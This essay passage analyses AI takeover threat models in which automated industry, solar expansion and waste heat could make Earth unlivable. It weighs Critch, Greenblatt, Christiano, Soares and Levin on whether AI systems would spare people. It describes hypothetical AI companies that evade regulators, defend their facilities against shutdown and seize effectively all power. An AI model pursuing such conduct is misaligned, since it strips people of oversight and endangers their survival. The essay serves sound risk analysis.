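2. Automated companies in materials, construction and utilities trade more and more with one another, until they can manage without any outside supplier. Machines replace nearly all their staff, who get generous payoffs.
3. The companies sell people plenty of cheap goods. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and courts find no harm to consumers.
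4. People realise that the companies' goals conflict with human survival. By then the companies' facilities are well defended and people rely on them for basic needs, so nobody can shut them down.
5. The companies no longer need to keep people happy. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out.

In another version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In a third, banks automate to keep up, and countries relax their rules to attract the companies. Every version ends the same way because competition favours whoever produces fastest. Critch concludes that making one AI system safe, or shutting down one company, may not be enough, and suggests reducing the competitive pressure.

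The last step is the weakest, because Critch doesn't say what the companies would do that ruins farmland. And competition alone doesn't explain why machines would be worse than people, since companies run by people also damage things everyone needs.

Suppose each of 1,000 companies can gain $10 from an activity that does $100 of damage, shared equally among all the companies. Each company bears only 10 cents of the damage it causes, so they all go ahead, and each loses $100 to gain $10. They would all be better off under a law that stopped them, and might well support one. If the damage fell only on people outside the companies, the companies would gain nothing from such a law. People would have to impose it, and in Critch's story they have lost the power to do so. This is an inference from the story, not an argument that Critch makes.

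### Farmland under solar panels

A later scenario gives a reason for the loss of farmland. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all people ("omnicide") by who intended the deaths: states, other institutions, individuals, AI systems or nobody.

In the scenario where nobody intends mass human death, robots win legal rights, take over almost all paid work from 2030 and become the main consumers. Covering farmland with solar panels and other machine infrastructure becomes more profitable than growing crops. Food runs short, few people can afford what is left, and most people starve within a few years. Machines also deliberately kill some violent protesters.

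The scenario's dates look much too early, since it makes humanoid robots commonplace from 2027 and they are still rare. The economics are more believable. A hectare of solar farm might produce 1 million kWh a year, worth $40,000 at 4 cents per kWh, while a hectare of wheat brings in about $900. Today the cost of the panels uses up most of that $40,000, and demand for the power is limited. Cheaper panels and a vast machine economy could remove both obstacles.

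A food shortage would not raise crop prices until farming became profitable again, as it normally would, because hungry people would have no income with which to outbid the machines. They would starve because they were poor, even though there was enough energy to feed them. At 10% efficiency, the electricity from one hectare of panels could make enough bacterial food for about 110 people if someone chose to use it that way, while the wheat the panels replaced would have fed about 15.

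### Does a hostile range of possibilities make disaster likely?

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, make a more general argument about "prepotent" AI, meaning technology that would change the Earth at least as much as people have and that no group of people could stop. In their Human Fragility Argument, they claim that people could not survive most possible future states of the Earth, and conclude that deploying prepotent AI with no effort to make it safe would probably bring about one of those states.

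AI systems could plausibly do without the habitat that people need. People need oxygen, liquid water, air and water free of poisons, complex food, and a narrow range of temperature, pressure and radiation. Machines already work under the sea, in space and on Mars. Those machines all came from factories on Earth, though, so a rover's ability to work on Mars doesn't show that its supply chain could work in similar conditions.

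The conclusion doesn't follow from this claim alone. The chance of disaster is

P(unsurvivable) = the sum of p(s) over every unsurvivable state s

where *p*(*s*) is the probability of state *s*. If 999 of 1,000 possible states are unsurvivable and all are equally likely, the chance is 99.9%. If those 999 states share only 10% of the probability, it is 10%. Most conceivable temperatures would kill a person, but tomorrow's temperature probably won't, because the weather starts from where it is today.

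Critch and Krueger partly acknowledge this. They compare an "arbitrarily generated" AI system to an arbitrarily generated planet, but note that the risk depends on which systems people would build and how much effort they put into safety. Developers select systems by training them on human writing and rejecting those that obviously harm customers. This may be far from enough to make the systems safe, but it makes counting possible states a poor guide to the risk.

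The argument is better without the counting. Critch and Krueger also say that any single route to disaster is unlikely, but that there are many of them. Suppose people need seven conditions, and each has an independent chance *q* of failing. The chance that all seven hold is

(1 − q)⁷

which is 93% if *q* is 1%, 48% if it is 10%, and 8% if it is 30%.

The conditions for human survival are not equally vulnerable, since harvests fail far more easily than oxygen runs out. The argument therefore depends mostly on food, temperature and poisons. It holds only if there is a reason to expect machines to push one of these outside the range humans can survive. Rapid industrial growth would be one such reason.

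### Heat from a growing industry

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. They use about 20 terawatts (TW, or trillion watts), and the Earth's surface is about 510 trillion square metres, so the heat averages

20 ÷ 510 ≈ 0.039 watts per square metre

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, get the same figure to one digit. They contrast it with the 2.7 watts per square metre of heating from the greenhouse gases people have added. The waste heat is negligible today, but six doublings of energy use would multiply it by 64:

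0.039 × 64 ≈ 2.5 watts per square metre

An industry that used 1,280 TW would heat the planet nearly as much as today's extra greenhouse gases do, even if it released no carbon dioxide.

This calculation assumes that the energy comes from fuels such as uranium, that all of it turns to heat on Earth, and that nobody cools the planet to compensate. It also assumes the heat is spread evenly, whereas cities and factories would be much hotter than average. Six doublings of output would take fewer than six doublings of energy if machines became more efficient.

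To convert the heat into warming, Balbi and Lingam balance what the Earth absorbs against what it radiates. With their figures, the formula is

warming = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^¼ − 1]

where *Q* is the waste heat in watts per square metre, 238 is the sunlight absorbed, and 288 is the Earth's average temperature in kelvin. The formula leaves out feedbacks such as melting ice and extra water vapour, so it probably gives too low an answer. The last column of the table includes them by using the earlier rule of thumb of 3°C for every 3.7 watts, which becomes unreliable for large changes.

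| Doublings of energy use | Energy use | Waste heat per square metre | Warming without feedbacks | Warming with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,280 TW | 2.5 watts | 0.8°C | 2°C |
| 9 | 10,200 TW | 20 watts | 6°C | Perhaps 16°C |
| 12 | 82,000 TW | 160 watts | 40°C | Outside the rule's range |

Balbi and Lingam cite modelling in which rapid warming of about 6°C could cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. At about 42°C of warming, the Earth could start to lose its oceans as water vapour rose high into the atmosphere and escaped to space.

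At today's growth of about 2% a year, energy use would take around 300 years to double nine times. If it doubled every year, as output might in a fully automated industry, this would take nine years. The oceans would delay some of the resulting warming.

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) sets the limit at an Earth surface temperature of 100°C. From a starting temperature of 288 kelvin, its formula gives about 13 doublings, which would take about 310 years at 3% annual growth, or 62 years at 15%, the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would benefit if industry moved into space, but the physics is standard. The 100°C limit is far too high for people, who would die much earlier.

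#### Would solar power avoid the heat?

Solar panels use sunlight that would mostly have warmed the ground anyway. They add heat because they are darker than what they cover. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfect panels would add at most 30% as much heat as the power they supplied. Real panels do worse. If they turn 20% of the sunlight into electricity, reflect 5%, and cover desert that reflected 30%, then for each unit of electricity they add

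(0.30 − 0.05) ÷ 0.20 = 1.25 units of heat

A nuclear plant adds about three units, counting both its waste heat and the electricity it supplies. Panels floating on a dark sea would add very little.

Solar power would take up a lot of land. In sunny places, panels average about 40 watts per square metre over day and night, so 1,280 TW would need 32 million square kilometres, roughly the area of all the world's deserts. Another doubling of output would take the same area again from farmland, forest or the sea. A solar-powered industry could therefore start to displace farms at about the time its heat became a serious problem.

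#### When the machines would stop

In Lovelock's account, electronic beings would protect the living world to keep the Earth cool, but machines can stand far more heat than people and crops can. If people could tolerate the heat from nine doublings of machine industry and machines could tolerate the heat from twelve, the industry could grow another eightfold after the Earth had become deadly to people.

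Offsetting the heat from six doublings would be cheap. It would require reflecting about 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, and at the sulphur-spraying prices given earlier, cancelling 2°C of warming would cost $20 billion to $40 billion a year. Offsetting the heat from nine doublings would require reflecting about 8%, which spraying probably couldn't achieve. Machine industry could then keep growing without killing people only if most of the growth happened in space.

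### What it would cost to spare people

Feeding everyone would take very little of such an industry's power. Making food for eight billion people from electricity would take about 8 TW, or 0.6% of the industry's power after six doublings and 0.08% after nine. Even if machines captured all the sun's light, leaving the Earth its share would reduce their supply by only about one part in 2.2 billion.

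In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, considers a takeover in which AI systems acting against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the systems' industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, similarly guesses in a comment on Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* that the delay from keeping the Earth livable would be "more like a month than a year". Neither he nor Greenblatt derives the figure, which depends on how quickly industry could move off the Earth.

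A month matters so little because they are thinking of AI systems that plan to spread across the universe. Distant galaxies are moving out of reach as space expands. If a year's delay puts about one ten-billionth of the reachable resources out of reach, a month's delay costs

1 ÷ (12 × 10 billion) ≈ 1 part in 120 billion

This fraction falls within Christiano's range of one in a billion to one in a trillion for the extra resources AI could get by killing everyone. He points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more on many minor goals, including protecting nature.

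Greenblatt notes that AI systems with only a slight concern for people might spare them but not their habitat, keeping them in shelters while the oceans boiled. Preserving the Earth would take more resources than sheltering people, though he thinks it would still probably take less than a billionth of those available. People in shelters would depend completely on whoever ran their food tanks.

### Would AI systems pay even that?

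A system that gives human survival no weight would not give up even a small amount of resources to protect a habitat it does not need. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, argues that such a system would use the energy in living things simply because the energy is there. From memory, he says that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area.

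His figure holds up for land. Burning the 550 billion tonnes of carbon in living things would release about 150 megajoules per square metre of land, at roughly 40 megajoules per kilogram of carbon. Sunlight delivers an average of about 16 megajoules per square metre each day, so all life on Earth contains only about nine days' worth of the sunlight that falls on land. Christiano calls the gain a rounding error, but a truly indifferent system would still take the energy as long as it exceeded the energy needed to collect it.

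Soares also argues that people who had built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, might build another, so the first would be safer killing them than leaving them alone. A commenter replied that guarding them would take very few resources, even with several AI guards for each person.

The main dispute is over how likely indifference is. In *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024), which reprints part of the debate, Christiano argues that people devote more than a millionth of their resources to helping weaker creatures. Because AI systems learn to imitate people and training rewards them for seeming kind, he sees no good reason to expect them to be a million times less kind. Soares replies that there are countless ways to care about what people want, and that most of them would not leave people alive and well. For example, if a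 system granted every wish literally, only the most careful people might survive.

Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that AI systems would have some small motive to keep people alive, either their own or one that other powerful beings paid them to have. He puts the chance that a small motive would not be enough at about 20%, so

0.85 × 0.80 = 68%

is the chance that it exists and suffices. A commenter on his notes couldn't honestly put the chance of even slight concern above 10% to 15%. Replacing 85% with 12% cuts the result to about 10%. Nobody knows how to measure this number for systems that don't yet exist, so neither result deserves much confidence.

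If AI systems did not care whether humans survived, humans could not rely on trade with them to stay alive. Economists have shown that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, points out in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that this doesn't guarantee that the weaker party earns enough to live on. For example, horses could still pull carts after the car was invented, but their work was no longer always worth the price of their hay.

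### Rivals change the price

A single AI system with no rivals could afford to wait a month. A system in a race might not. If each competitor's industry doubles every year, one that stops for a month falls behind by

1 − 2^(−1/12) ≈ 6%

and one that stops for a year ends up half the size of its rivals. So a delay that costs a lone system one part in 120 billion costs a competing system one part in 18, and could lose it a war.

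Christiano thinks conflict between AI systems is the most likely reason people would die after a takeover. Greenblatt also says that a slight concern for people might not save them if rival systems raced to expand and could not coordinate. Soares doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks one system could quickly become too strong to challenge.

The Production Web involves the same problem without a war. If all the companies agreed to slow down by a month, none would fall behind the others. But at least some would have to care enough about people to propose the agreement, and all would need a way to detect cheating.

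### War without a shared habitat

Countries that depend on trade with one another have a reason not to fight. In another scenario from Critch and Tsimerman, robots and cheap solar power let countries mine, farm and manufacture for themselves, so they lose that reason and come to see one another as expendable. Armies hand control of their drones to AI systems with fixed rules for retaliation. Small violations set off larger attacks, and the machines keep fighting even as people die out.

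That scenario is about trade. Extending it to the biosphere is an inference, but the logic is similar. Suppose that a method of attack raises one side's chance of winning by Δ, that victory is worth *V* to that side, and that the damage to its own habitat costs it *D*. Ignoring retaliation, the side gains from using the method if

Δ × V > D

If Δ is 5%, *V* is 100 and *D* is 40, the gain is only 5, which is less than *D*, so the side holds back. If it doesn't need the habitat, *D* is zero, so even a small advantage is worth taking. It could also credibly threaten to ruin everyone's harvests, since it would lose nothing by doing so.

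People have damaged habitats when the harm fell on others. American forces sprayed Agent Orange on forests in Vietnam but not at home. The danger doesn't require AI systems to be in command, because a human government with food factories for its own supporters could also lose the restraint that comes from needing the habitat.

Two machine armies might still avoid a nuclear war because it would damage machine industry as well as crops. They would have much less reason to avoid poisoning rivers or spreading a crop disease.

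### Would people fight back first?

In a post on the forum LessWrong, John Clark Levin argues that people would resist desperately if they saw that industry was about to boil the oceans. Either they would defeat the AI systems early, or the systems would exterminate them to remove the threat. He therefore expects either relatively few deaths or something close to extinction, and puts the chance that AI kills between 1% and 99% of people at 8%.

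This is a good objection to any story in which billions die as bystanders and the rest live on undisturbed. It is less convincing against the Production Web, where the harm builds up slowly and people depend on the companies that cause it. In one version, governments don't try to stop the companies because doing so would mean a civil war against them and everyone who relies on them. People have also put up with slow environmental damage for decades while it made goods cheaper.

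Levin also thinks AI systems may behave irrationally, in which case calculations of what they would give up by sparing people would not predict their actions. Greenblatt also lists irrationality as a risk, but gives it less weight.

The table shows where they differ. The estimates in the last column are all rough guesses.

| | Motives of the AI systems | Speed and competition | What happens to people |
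|---|---|---|---|
| Critch | Maximising production | Gradual, with constant competition | They die out as resources run down |
| Greenblatt | Probably some slight concern for people | A short delay is affordable, except in a race | After a takeover, about half die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction |
| Christiano | Quite possibly some slight concern | War between AI systems is the main danger | About a 50% chance that a takeover kills billions |
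| Soares | No useful concern unless people solve a very hard problem | One system wins quickly | An indifferent system kills everyone |
| Levin | Often irrational | People resist before industry kills them | After a takeover, about 89% die on average |

The disagreement about competition may be the easiest of these to act on, because governments can see how many companies and countries are racing, while nobody can yet check whether a future AI system would care even slightly about people. Governments can also try to agree on limits while they still control the factories. Limits on using energy or converting farmland would protect people even from systems with no concern for them, as long as someone could enforce the limits.
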